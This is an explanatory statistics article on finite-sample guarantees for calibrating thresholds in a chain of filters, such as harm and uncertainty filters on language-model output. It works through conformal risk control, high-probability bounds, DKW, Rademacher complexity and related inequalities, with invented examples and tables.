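# Finite-sample guarantees for calibrating a sequence of decision thresholds

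## What does it mean to guarantee a filter's error rate from a finite sample?

Many automated systems make decisions by comparing a number with a cut-off. A spam filter scores how suspicious a message looks and moves it to the junk folder if the score is too high. A screening test similarly compares a concentration in the blood with a cut-off. People usually choose the cut-off using a limited sample of past cases, but the error rate that matters is the one on future cases. Threshold calibration is the statistical study of how to make that choice. Much of the field aims for guarantees that are *distribution-free*, meaning they hold whatever the population of cases looks like, and *finite-sample*, meaning they hold at the available sample size rather than only in the limit of infinite data.

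Statisticians in the 1940s already worked with tolerance regions, which are sets computed from a sample that contain, for instance, 90% of future observations with 99% probability, according to *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). In the late 1990s Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop conformal prediction, which attaches a related guarantee to the output of any predictive model. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended it to many other kinds of error. Setting several cut-offs that depend on one another is harder. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this for a generative model whose every output passes through a series of filters, so that each filter stays within its own budget.

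### A chain of two filters

A system can screen a language model's answers in stages before users see them. Another model first rates how harmful an answer looks, and if the rating is too high, the user gets a refusal instead. Otherwise, the next check measures how unsure the language model was while writing the answer, and a high value also leads to a refusal. Joshi and colleagues ran a three-stage chain of this kind, with two harm ratings from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and, as the measure of uncertainty, perplexity (roughly, how improbable the model found its own words). Every stage returned the same refusal, but a stage could also do something milder, such as putting a warning in front of the answer.

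Stage j computes a *score*, S_j, for each case, and a high score means a suspected problem. The stage acts on the case if the score is above its *threshold*, λ_j, so a lower threshold makes a stricter stage. A *filter chain* runs its stages in a fixed order, and the first score above its threshold determines what happens to the case. To choose the thresholds, the system's provider collects a *calibration set* of n cases that were not used to train the scores. Here are ten invented cases, sorted by harm score, with a human reviewer's verdict in the last column.

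| Case | Harm score S₁ | Uncertainty score S₂ | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | no |
| B | 0.10 | 0.75 | no |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | no |
| D | 0.22 | 0.55 | no |
| E | 0.30 | 0.90 | no |
| F | 0.38 | 0.40 | yes |
| G | 0.45 | 0.10 | no |
| H | 0.60 | 0.65 | no |
| I | 0.72 | 0.85 | no |
| J | 0.91 | 0.50 | yes |

A *loss* puts a price on one case at given thresholds. It can be any number between 0 and a known maximum. The simplest choice charges 1 for a refusal:

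L₁(λ₁) = 1 if S₁ > λ₁, and 0 otherwise

L₂(λ₁, λ₂) = 1 if S₁ ≤ λ₁ and S₂ > λ₂, and 0 otherwise

The losses in *MultiRisk* have this form, but with a cost that may vary from case to case in place of the 1. The *risk* R_j is the average loss over the population of all future cases, and the *target* β_j is its maximum allowed value. If β₁ is 0.2 and β₂ is 0.1, the harm stage may refuse at most a fifth of all answers and the uncertainty stage at most a tenth, where the total includes answers that never reached that stage.

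A *risk curve* plots the risk against the threshold. Nobody can observe the population curve, because it averages the loss over cases that have not happened yet. The empirical curve averages the same loss over the calibration set. For stage 1, the table gives an empirical curve that equals 1 below 0.05 and drops by 0.1 at each harm score, reaching 0.3 at 0.45, 0.2 at 0.60, 0.1 at 0.72 and 0 at 0.91. The curve never rises because L₁ never rises as the threshold increases. A loss that only falls or only rises with the threshold is called *monotone*. A very high threshold would meet any target for refusals but filter nothing, so the provider wants the lowest threshold that meets the target.

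### Which errors the loss counts

With λ₁ = 0.60 and λ₂ = 0.75, the ten cases meet both targets exactly. Stage 1 refuses I and J, and stage 2 refuses E. According to the reviewer's verdicts, refusing J was right, but I and E are *false alarms*, harmless cases that some stage stops, and F is a *miss*, a harmful case that passes every stage. The correct refusal of J added as much to the two losses as the mistaken refusal of I, and F added nothing.

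A guarantee covers only the loss its provider chose, so a limit on refusals does not also limit misses. A provider who wants to limit misses has to define a loss that counts them. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this in a medical example, where the loss is the share of a gut polyp's pixels that an image model fails to mark.

A method that bounds one error rate can leave the other high. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) applied an established method to the COMPAS records on criminal reoffending. The method holds one of the two misclassification rates below 25% with high probability. Over 1,000 random partitions of the data, that rate was centred below 25%, but the other rate, which the method does not bound, was well above 25%.

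### Why meeting the target on the sample is too optimistic

The obvious procedure, used above for stage 1, is to pick the lowest threshold at which the empirical refusal rate meets the target, here 0.60. For any ten distinct scores, this procedure picks the eighth-lowest, which leaves two of the ten above it. The measured refusal rate is therefore always 20%, whether the true rate at that threshold is 15% or 40%. Because the measured rate is the same for every such sample, it is no evidence of the true rate, and the data used to choose the threshold cannot also be used to judge it.

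Ten distinct scores divide the line into eleven gaps. If a new case is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall into each gap. Three of the gaps lie above the eighth-lowest score, so the average refusal rate on new cases is 3/11, or about 27%, compared with the 20% target.

More data shrinks this overshoot quickly. With 1,000 cases the same argument gives 201/1001, or 20.1%. But more data does not remove the chance of ending up over the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, with half the points on average coming from each of two overlapping bell curves. In each set they chose the lowest threshold whose measured false positive rate was at most 5%. Only about half of the 1,000 thresholds had a true rate below 5%.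 They then tried five-fold cross-validation, which measures the error on five separate portions of the data and averages the results, and about half the thresholds still had a true rate above 5%. This is expected, because averaging over five equal portions gives the overall measured rate again.

Joshi and colleagues prove that thresholds set by matching the empirical curves can have arbitrarily large risks, whatever the budgets. Yet in their experiment with 500 calibration cases, this naive method and their corrected one behaved very similarly. With a few hundred cases, the naive method will often be good enough for someone who cares only about average risk, but not for someone who needs to know that the particular threshold they have set is safe.

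### Two forms of guarantee

These two wishes correspond to two formulas. Write λ̂ for the threshold that a procedure computes from the calibration set. Since the set is a random draw, so is λ̂, and so is the true risk R(λ̂). An *expectation guarantee* bounds its mean:

E[R(λ̂)] ≤ β

The expectation runs over all the calibration sets that the provider might have drawn. As R is itself an average over new cases, there is an equivalent reading: draw n calibration cases and one new case, calibrate on the n, and the expected loss on the new one is at most β. A *high-probability guarantee* adds a tolerance δ, for which Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value:

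P(R(λ̂) ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability here is over calibration sets only. For all but a fraction δ of them, the resulting threshold has a true risk at or below the target.

The table below shows the difference for the ten invented cases when the threshold is always the eighth-, ninth- or tenth-lowest harm score. The third column follows from the eleven gaps. The fourth comes from a formula by Tong and colleagues for the chance that the k-th lowest of n independent scores is too low a threshold. That chance equals the probability of at least k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability 1 − β.

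| Threshold λ₁ | Measured refusal rate | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th lowest (0.60) | 20% | 27% | 68% |
| 9th lowest (0.72) | 10% | 18% | 38% |
| 10th lowest (0.91) | 0% | 9% | 11% |

Always taking the ninth score satisfies the expectation guarantee at 20%, but the provider still exceeds the target with nearly two in five calibration sets. No score in the table is high enough for a high-probability guarantee with δ = 5%. That guarantee requires at least fourteen cases, because 0.8¹⁴ is the first power of 0.8 below 0.05.

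The spread is smaller at more realistic sample sizes, but still noticeable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the exact distribution of the true success rate for a procedure with an expectation guarantee of 90%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the true rate typically lies between 88% and 92%. A filter with a refusal target of 10% would therefore typically have a true rate between about 8% and 12%, which is fixed at calibration and unknown to the provider.

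*Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans et al., 2024) compares the expectation and high-probability guarantees for neural networks that stop computing early once they are confident enough, and calls the high-probability form the stronger one. That form is closer to what a provider needs, because a provider calibrates once and deploys the result, but neither form implies the other at the same β. An expectation guarantee allows half of all calibration sets to give a risk of 2β if the other half give zero. A high-probability guarantee does not limit the risk for the fraction δ of calibration sets on which it may fail, so for a loss of at most 1 the average risk could reach nearly β + δ.

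Both forms also average over the population of new cases, so a guarantee can hold overall while the procedure fails for a particular group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with two groups, of 90% and 10%, and a procedure that is always right for the first and always wrong for the second. Its overall success rate is still the promised 90%. Similarly, a filter could meet a 10% refusal target while refusing every question in one minority language and none in any other.

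### What the sample must share with future cases

The argument from the eleven gaps assumed that the new case was equally likely to land in any of them. The exact condition is that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that all orderings of the n calibration cases and the new case are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases can be dependent. If a provider shuffles a fixed log of 1,000 prompts, calibrates on 999 and tests on the last, the cases are exchangeable but dependent, because each draw removes a prompt from the pool. Eleven copies of a single randomly chosen prompt are also exchangeable, although ten of them carry no more information than one.

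The copies show why the two guarantees need different assumptions. With ten copies, a guarantee about the average loss on the next case still holds, but the measured rate is always 0 or 1 whatever the population looks like, so we can't say that it probably lies near the true rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore need only exchangeability for their expectation guarantee, while Bates and colleagues assume independent draws for their high-probability guarantee. Bates and colleagues use inequalities such as Hoeffding's, which limit how far an average of independent terms is likely to stray from its mean.

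*MultiRisk* bounds each stage's risk when cases are exchangeable. It also shows that the chosen thresholds come close to the best filter possible with full knowledge of the population, but this result requires independent draws. Rava and Gang assume that cases are independent within each of two classes, but allow the proportions of the classes to differ between the calibration set and future cases.

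The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor. A harm rater that produces random noise can still have a valid bound on its refusal rate, though it will be useless. The developers can train the rater on data from a different source, but they must keep the calibration cases out of the training data. A model scores examples it was trained on differently from new ones, so a new case would no longer be interchangeable with the calibration cases.

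### What a second stage adds

Suppose the provider raises λ₁ from 0.60 to 0.72 to get the expectation guarantee for stage 1. Case I now passes the harm check and reaches stage 2, which refuses it because its uncertainty score of 0.85 is above λ₂ = 0.75. The measured refusal rate of stage 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, twice its target, although λ₂ has not changed. A later stage receives only the cases that earlier stages let through, so L₂ grows as λ₁ rises, even though it falls as λ₂ rises.

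The other difficulty is that λ̂₁ is random and comes from the same calibration cases. Under the naive rule, exactly eight of the ten calibration cases reach stage 2 by construction, while a new case reaches it with an average probability of 8/11, or 73%. Because only the calibration cases helped set the first threshold, they and the new case no longer play the symmetrical roles that the exchangeability argument requires. Joshi and colleagues restore the symmetry by calibrating stage 2 with slightly higher values in place of λ̂₁, which they can compare with a threshold that treats all n + 1 cases alike.

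With two targets, separate high-probability guarantees give a weaker guarantee that both limits hold together. Two guarantees at 95% ensure only that both limits hold with at least 90% probability, so Rava and Gang require the chance of violating either limit to be at most δ. They point out that checking that both measured errors are below their limits does not ensure this, for much the same reason as with one threshold. The expectation form needs no additional joint guarantee, because each mean is either within its target or not.

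A more general approach is *uniform convergence*, which means that the empirical risk is close to the population risk at every threshold at once. If the two never differ by more than ε, then a measured risk of at most β − ε implies a true risk of at most β, regardless of how or in what order the thresholds were chosen. A single monotone risk does not require this. Bates and colleagues use a bound that holds at each threshold separately, and note that they would need a uniform bound without monotonicity. The risk of stage 2 rises in one threshold and falls in the other, so their method does not apply directly. How useful such a bound is depends on how small ε can be for a given n, even for a single stage.

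## How far can the measured risk curve lie from the true one?

This section considers a single stage, with the thresholds of all earlier stages fixed at values chosen without using the calibration data. The gap at a threshold λ is |R̂(λ) − R(λ)|, where R̂ is the stage's empirical risk curve and R is its population risk curve. A uniform bound ε means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most ε at every threshold simultaneously. The bounds below assume independent calibration cases.

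With 500 calibration cases, δ = 5% and losses of 0 or 1, the available inequalities give values of ε from 0.061 to more than 2. A value above 1 is useless because two averages of numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

### One threshold, fixed in advance

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 handles a single threshold. If the n losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1, then at any fixed λ

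P(|R̂(λ) − R(λ)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 500 and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69/1000), or 0.061. A provider who only wants to rule out a true risk far above the measured one can use the one-sided version. It replaces log(2/δ) with log(1/δ) and gives 0.055.

The proof uses independence in one place, to write the average of exp(s·X) as a product of n separate averages, where X is the sum of the n losses minus its mean. Each of these averages is at most exp(s²/8). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that X exceeds nε. The bound is smallest at s = 4ε, which gives exp(−2nε²) for deviations in each direction.

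The product step fails once the threshold depends on the data. Under the naive rule, the stage always refuses exactly two of the ten invented cases, so any nine of the losses at λ̂ determine the tenth, and the losses are not independent.

For each threshold, at most 5% of the possible calibration sets give a gap above 0.061, but these sets differ from one threshold to another. A procedure that uses the whole curve to choose a threshold can therefore end up at one where the gap exceeds 0.061. How much this matters depends on how many rules the procedure can choose from. Suppose a stage could refuse any set of scores, not just those above a cut-off. If the scores are continuous, the rule "refuse everything except the 500 exact scores in the calibration set" has a measured refusal rate of 0 and a true refusal rate of 1. Every calibration set therefore has a rule with a gap of 1, even though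 Hoeffding's inequality holds for every fixed rule. Thresholds are much less flexible than arbitrary sets, and the bounds that follow use this in different ways.

### A grid of thresholds

The simplest repair is to allow only N thresholds, listed in advance. The chance that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the *union bound*). If each threshold may fail with probability δ/N, the chance of any failure is at most δ. The one-sided Hoeffding margin becomes

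ε = √(log(N/δ)/(2n))

For a grid of 101 thresholds at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the bound is 0.087, or 0.091 in the two-sided version. The bound grows slowly as the grid is refined, because N appears only inside the logarithm. It is 0.100 for 1,001 thresholds and 0.110 for 10,001.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) frames the same idea as hypothesis testing. For each threshold on the grid, it tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above the target, and it keeps the thresholds whose p-value is at most δ/N. The risk curve can have any shape. The paper also points out that the correction is wasteful because the results at nearby thresholds depend strongly on one another. If the measured rate is far off at 0.50, it is almost certainly far off at 0.51 as well, but the union bound adds the two probabilities as if the failures never coincided.

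A score with few possible values, such as a grade from one to five, already gives a finite grid of thresholds, because moving the threshold between two adjacent grades changes nothing. For such scores, Joshi and colleagues combine Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound. They bound the error in the average cost at each value and then add up the errors, so their margin contains the number of values as a factor. But the probability of failure shrinks almost exponentially in n, and they use this to show that the calibrated thresholds equal the ideal ones with high probability once n is large enough.

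For a monotone curve, a bound on a grid also extends to everything between the grid points. Take stage 1 with a continuous score, and place 199 thresholds where the true curve has fallen by 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. Nobody knows where these thresholds lie, but they do not depend on the sample, so the union bound applies to them. Its two-sided margin is 0.095. Now let λ lie between two neighbours a < b on this grid. Since both curves only fall,

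R̂(λ) ≤ R̂(a) ≤ R(a) + 0.095 ≤ R(λ) + 0.005 + 0.095

and the same reasoning with b gives the lower limit. So the gap is at most 0.100 at every threshold on the line. The only extra ingredient was that the curves do not rise.

### Every threshold at once

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) uses the order of the thresholds more fully. Let F(λ) be the share of the population with a score at or below λ, and F̂(λ) the same share in a sample of n independent scores. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the largest gap between the two exceeds ε with probability at most C·exp(−2nε²) for some constant C. In 1990 Pascal Massart showed that C can be 2:

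P(sup over λ of |F̂(λ) − F(λ)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The refusal rate of stage 1 is 1 − F(λ), so its gap equals the gap in F. For a later stage with the earlier thresholds fixed, we assign a score of minus infinity to each case that an earlier stage caught. The loss L₂ is then 1 exactly when this altered score is above λ₂, so the inequality applies as before.

The right-hand side is identical to Hoeffding's for one threshold, so the margin at n = 500 is again 0.061, but it now holds at all thresholds together. Covering infinitely many thresholds doesn't widen the margin because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for a single threshold. If the true refusal rate is 50%, where the measured rate varies most, the gap exceeds 0.061 in only about 0.6% of samples of 500. At a true rate of 10%, this happens in fewer than one sample in 10,000. DKW is nearly tight for continuous scores, since the largest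 gap along the whole curve exceeds 0.061 in just under 5% of samples.

The inequality can be this sharp for every population because only the order of the scores matters. Replacing each score with its percentile in the population leaves every gap between the measured and true curves unchanged, so a single calculation for uniform scores covers all continuous scores. Neighbouring thresholds also share nearly all of their refused cases, so their errors are correlated.

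With a refusal target of 10% and a margin of 0.061, a threshold qualifies only if it refuses at most 19 of the 500 calibration cases, or 3.8%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400.

DKW requires a single ordered threshold and the same cost for every refusal. If refusing one user costs 1 and refusing another costs 0.3, the risk curve is no longer one minus a distribution function, and the inequality does not apply directly. *MultiRisk* allows costs to vary and uses a more general tool.

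### Rademacher complexity

The tool measures how easily a class of functions can match pure noise. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, give the standard textbook definition. For a sample D of n cases z₁, …, zₙ and a class G of functions, the *Rademacher complexity* is

R_D(G) = (1/n)·E_σ[sup over g in G of Σ σᵢ·g(zᵢ)]

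Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. For each draw of signs, we pick the function that matches them best. The average is over the signs only, and the sample stays fixed.

For thresholds, we can calculate this quantity from a random walk. If we sort the ten invented cases from the highest harm score to the lowest and give each a random sign, a threshold selects the top k cases for some k from 0 to 10, and the sum of their signs is the walk's position after k steps. The best threshold is the one where the walk is highest. Over ten steps the highest point is 2.08 on average, so the complexity is 2.08/10, or about 0.21. With 500 cases it falls to about 0.035. If a stage could refuse any set of cases, the best set would be all the cases with plus signs. On average these are half the cases, so the complexity would be 0.5 for any number of cases.

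The complexity can also be 0.5 in practice. Gao and colleagues study classifiers whose output users read as a probability. One of their examples is a support vector machine, which has one weight per input feature, with a fitted curve that converts its raw output into a probability. They prove that the complexity is exactly 0.5 if there are fewer training cases than features and the cases are linearly independent. The training data then can't confirm that the probabilities are right, so one needs separate validation data. For a single score fixed beforehand, they find that the complexity shrinks at the rate √(log n/n).

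### From random signs to the gap

Let Δ be the largest gap between the measured and true risk curves. The proof first shows that Δ stays close to its mean, then bounds that mean by the complexity to show that Δ is small.

The first part uses the *bounded differences* inequality, also known as McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one of the n calibration cases changes R̂(λ) by at most 1/n at every threshold, so it changes Δ by at most 1/n. For any function of independent cases with this property, the chance of exceeding the mean by more than τ is at most exp(−2nτ²). With 500 cases and δ = 5%, Δ is therefore at most its mean plus 0.055 with probability at least 95%. This step uses no special property of thresholds, so it would also hold for a class of arbitrary sets.

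Bounding the mean takes a trick called *symmetrization*. Imagine a second set of n cases from the same population, with its own empirical curve R̂′. Since R is the mean of R̂′, the average of the largest gap between R̂ and R is no greater than the average of the largest gap between R̂ and R̂′. The difference between the two empirical curves is an average of n terms, each of the form "loss of case i in the first set minus loss of case i in the second". Swapping the two cases flips the sign of their term, and it changes no probabilities because both cases come from the same population. One can therefore multiply every term by a random sign without changing the mean. Splitting the signed sum into a part for each set then yields two copies of the complexity:

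E[Δ] ≤ 2·Rₙ

Here Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity averaged over samples. To cover a gap in either direction, its definition must use the absolute value of the sum, which raises Rₙ for thresholds at n = 500 from about 0.035 to about 0.055. Joshi and colleagues take both parts of the argument from Martin Wainwright's 2019 textbook on high-dimensional statistics, but allow somewhat more for the deviation from the mean.

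### Why half-lines have VC dimension 1

The random-walk calculation gives the complexity directly, but most classes have no such shortcut, and proofs usually rely on the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of points that a class of sets can split in every possible way. For a threshold λ, the refused scores form the half-line above λ. Half-lines can split one point in both ways, since a score can be inside or outside. Given two scores a < b, a half-line can contain both, neither, or only b, but never only a. The VC dimension of half-lines is therefore 1. Intervals, which Gao and colleagues use, have VC dimension 2, because an interval that contains the outer two of three scores must also contain the middle one.

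Because half-lines have a small VC dimension, they can pick out only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ subsets of n different scores. For one fixed subset, the sum of the random signs has tails at least as thin as those of a normal distribution with variance n, and the largest of N such sums is on average at most √(2n·log N). Setting N = n + 1 and dividing by n gives a complexity of at most √(2·log(n + 1)/n), which is 0.158 for 500 cases. The bound from Wainwright's lemma for general classes, 4·√(log(n + 1)/n), has a larger constant and is 0.446 for 500 cases.

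As in the grid bound, the logarithm appears because counting patterns treats the n + 1 nested half-lines as unrelated sets. The random-walk argument gives no logarithm because successive positions of the walk differ by only one sign.

VC dimension depends only on the class of sets, whereas Rademacher complexity also depends on the population. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, note that the VC dimension determines how many cases a learner needs when it assumes nothing about the population. They show that Rademacher complexity plays this role in testable learning, where an algorithm may rely on an assumption about the population only after the data have passed a test of it. Uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for testable learning, but it is not necessary for ordinary learning on a known type of population, where a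 method can succeed even when no uniform bound holds. For thresholds on a continuous score, the choice of measure makes little difference, because the complexity depends only on the order of the cases and so is the same for every population.

### Costs that vary from case to case

If the action of stage j has a cost V that varies from case to case, one can write the stage's loss as a multiplier times a half-line:

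L_j = a·I(S_j > λ_j)

The indicator I(·) is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The multiplier a equals V for cases that reached stage j and 0 for the rest. It lies between 0 and V_max, the largest possible value of V, and does not depend on λ_j.

The *contraction lemma* of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand removes the multiplier. For each case i, let φᵢ be a function with φᵢ(0) = 0 that never increases the distance between two inputs. Applying each φᵢ to the i-th term of the signed sum raises the complexity by at most a factor of 2. Joshi and colleagues use φᵢ(t) = (aᵢ/V_max)·t, which does not increase distances because aᵢ/V_max is at most 1. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most 2·V_max times that of the half-lines. This bound holds for any fixed values of the earlier thresholds, because they affect only the multipliers.

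The factor of 2 is avoidable here. For plain multiplication, the complexity is a convex function of the multipliers, so over multipliers between −1 and 1 it is largest when each of them is −1 or 1. A multiplier of −1 only flips a random sign, which makes no difference. Joshi and colleagues keep the factor, insert Wainwright's lemma, and replace log(n + 1) with the larger 2·log n to get a tidier formula:

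Rₙ ≤ 8√2·V_max·√(log n/n)

Their final lemma combines this with symmetrization and bounded differences. For n ≥ 2 and any fixed earlier thresholds, with probability at least 1 − 2/√n, the gap is at every value of λ_j at most

(16√2 + 2)·V_max·√(log n/n)

The lemma applies to a corrected empirical curve, which adds one imaginary case with the maximum loss, V_max, and divides by n + 1. At n = 500 and V_max = 1, the corrected curve differs from the plain average by at most 0.002.

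### The numbers at n = 500

For V_max = 1, the lemma gives 2.75, with probability 91%. The table shows where in the proof the complexity grows.

| Step | Value at n = 500 |
|---|---|
| Complexity of half-lines, from the random walk | 0.055 |
| Bound from the VC dimension | 0.45 |
| Factor of 2 from the contraction lemma | 0.89 |
| 2·log n in place of log(n + 1) | 1.26 |
| Doubling from symmetrization | 2.52 |

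With 500 cases, the complexity bound is above 1 even before it is doubled, so it gives a provider no information. The lemma's total falls below 1 at about 5,200 cases and below 0.1 at about 830,000. Most, but not all, of this looseness comes from the general-purpose constants. Replacing the bound with the random-walk value of 0.055, doubling it, and adding 0.055 for the deviation from the mean still gives 0.165, nearly three times the DKW margin.

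This is not a flaw in *MultiRisk*, which uses the lemma to show how quickly the calibrated thresholds approach the ideal ones as n grows. If the true and empirical curves both fall and are never more than ε apart, the empirical curve reaches the target β between the points where the true curve reaches β + ε and β − ε. The constants do not affect the rate at which the thresholds converge, and the paper's guarantee on the average risk does not use the lemma.

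The order of the thresholds can still give a usable bound when costs vary. A cost V between 0 and 1 equals the share of levels t between 0 and 1 that lie below V. At each level, a case has loss 1 if its cost is above t and the stage acts on it, and 0 otherwise. DKW applies to this loss, and integrating its right-hand side shows that the largest gap between the measured and true curves is at most 0.040 on average. Averaging these curves over all levels gives the risk curve for the original costs, so its largest gap also has a mean of at most 0.040. Bounded differences add 0.055. The resulting bound is 0.094 at all thresholds, for any costs between 0 and 1, whereas the lemma gives 2.75 from the same 500 cases.

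The Rademacher approach is more useful where there is no such order, as with intervals, whole families of trained classifiers, or several thresholds that move at once. Gao and colleagues compare the number of positive cases with the sum of the predicted probabilities in every interval of scores, and bound how far the largest discrepancy in the sample can be from the largest in the population. Their bound is large for small samples. At n = 500 and δ = 5%, the margin exceeds 0.28 even before the complexity term is added. Rademacher bounds shrink as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, for a very wide range of problems, but for a single threshold and a few hundred cases, the bounds that use the ordering are the ones tight enough to be usable.

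### When the risk is small

The DKW margin is the same at every threshold, although a measured rate varies much less near 0 than near 50%. The standard deviation of a measured rate is √(R(1 − R)/n), where R is the true rate and n is the number of cases. With 500 cases, this is 2.2 percentage points at a true rate of 50% and 0.4 points at 1%. The DKW margin of 5.5 points is more than five times a refusal target of 1%, so a provider with that target would want a margin that shrinks with the standard deviation.

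An appendix to *Learn then Test* reviews bounds that do this by dividing the gap by the square root of the true rate. In one of them, by Martin Anthony and John Shawe-Taylor, the following holds at every threshold with probability at least 1 − δ:

(R − R̂)/√R ≤ √((4/n)·log(8(n + 1)/δ))

If no calibration case scores above the threshold, R̂ is 0 and the relative bound limits the true refusal rate to at most (4/n)·log(8(n + 1)/δ). This limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, much faster than DKW's 1/√n. But its constants are large, so it is tighter only when n is large, as Angelopoulos and colleagues say of such bounds for rare events. With 500 cases the limit is 9.0%, compared with 5.5% from the one-sided DKW margin. The relative bound becomes tighter at about 1,700 cases. With 10,000 cases it gives 0.6% against 1.2%, though DKW is still tighter at any threshold with a measured rate above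 about 1.4%.

At these sample sizes a grid does better for small rates, provided that the bound at each grid point takes the variance into account. The p-value in *Learn then Test* does so. Part of it is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, in which the p-value for a measured rate R̂ below the target β is

exp(−n·h(R̂, β)), where h(a, b) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The function h grows faster than the 2(β − R̂)² of the simple version when both rates are small. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine it with an inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus and take whichever p-value is smaller. The next table uses only the formula above. It shows each method's one-sided upper bound on the true refusal rate with 500 cases and δ = 5%.

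| Method | None of 500 refused | 5% refused | 30% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKW, all thresholds | 5.5% | 10.5% | 35.5% |
| Anthony and Shawe-Taylor, all thresholds | 9.0% | 17.6% | 51.6% |
| Grid of 101, simple Hoeffding | 8.7% | 13.7% | 38.7% |
| Grid of 101, sharper Hoeffding | 1.5% | 9.7% | 38.3% |

DKW gives the lowest limit when the stage refuses 30% of cases. When the stage refuses few or no cases, the grid with the sharper inequality gives a lower limit, and with no refusals DKW's limit is almost four times as high as the grid's. The grid also works for any losses between 0 and 1, so a provider with varying losses can use it unchanged.

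Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the relative bounds to losses other than 0 and 1, improved their constants, and compared them with multiple testing. One of their simulations had 5,000 cases, a grid of 1,000 thresholds and a risk that first falls and then rises along the grid. With a target of 0.2 and δ = 10%, the union bound certified thresholds up to 0.56, while the uniform bound certified none. When they applied both methods to labelling the objects in photographs, the results were almost the same.

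## How is a single threshold set so that the error stays under target?

Two rules turn the measured risk curve into a threshold when the loss is monotone. *Conformal risk control* gives an expectation guarantee, and *risk-controlling prediction sets* give a high-probability guarantee. Both take the lowest threshold at which a corrected version of the measured risk meets the target, but the high-probability correction is much larger. With 500 calibration cases, a 5% target and losses of 0 or 1, conformal risk control allows up to 24 cases with a loss of 1, while the tightest high-probability rule allows up to 16.

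In both rules, the loss L_i(λ) for case i lies between 0 and a maximum B and never increases as λ increases, as with the loss from refusals. For a loss that increases with the threshold, such as a count of misses, the same rules apply in reverse, and the highest qualifying threshold is chosen.

### One worst-case loss on top of the sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the calibration set as if it contained one more case, with the largest possible loss. Conformal risk control picks

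λ̂ = the lowest λ with (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ β

For the ten invented cases and a 20% target, one refusal gives (1 + 1)/11, or 18%, and two refusals give 27%. The rule therefore picks the ninth-lowest score, 0.72, as the argument from the eleven gaps did. For losses of 0 or 1, the rule is always the same as ordinary conformal prediction, but it also covers losses in between, such as the polyp loss.

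Rearranging the formula gives the condition R̂(λ) ≤ β − (B − β)/n. With 500 cases, a 5% target and B = 1, the measured risk only has to be at least 0.19 percentage points below the target. If no threshold qualifies, the rule uses the highest threshold, where by assumption no loss exceeds β. For a refusal filter, this threshold is above every possible score, so the filter refuses nothing. The imaginary case alone contributes B/(n + 1), so a 5% target with B = 1 requires at least 19 calibration cases.

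The proof compares λ̂ with λ′, the lowest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses, including the loss L_{n+1} of the new case, is at most β. Nobody can compute λ′ in practice.

1. The imaginary loss B is at least as large as the new case's real loss. Any threshold that satisfies the rule therefore also brings the average of the n + 1 real losses down to β or below, so λ̂ ≥ λ′. Since losses never rise with the threshold, L_{n+1}(λ̂) ≤ L_{n+1}(λ′).
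2. The threshold λ′ depends on the n + 1 loss curves but not on their order. Given these curves, exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to belong to the new case. The expected value of L_{n+1}(λ′) is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses at λ′, which is at most β.

Together the two steps give E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ β. The only technical condition is that the loss curves are right-continuous, which ensures that the average meets the target at λ′ itself, not just above it. The proof does not require independence or a bound on the gap between the measured and true risk.

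### How close the average risk comes to the target

The expectation guarantee alone leaves open how much of the budget goes unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a matching lower bound:

E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≥ β − 2B/(n + 1)

The average risk is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the target if the losses are independent and non-negative, and no fixed threshold has a positive chance of being a point where a loss curve jumps. One B/(n + 1) accounts for the imaginary loss, which can be far larger than the real one. The other accounts for the steps in the empirical curve, which can step over the target. The factor of 2 is necessary in general, but for losses of 0 or 1 the shortfall is at most 1/(n + 1). With 500 cases and a 5% target, the average risk is at least 4.6% for general losses with B = 1 and at least 4.8% for losses of 0 or 1.

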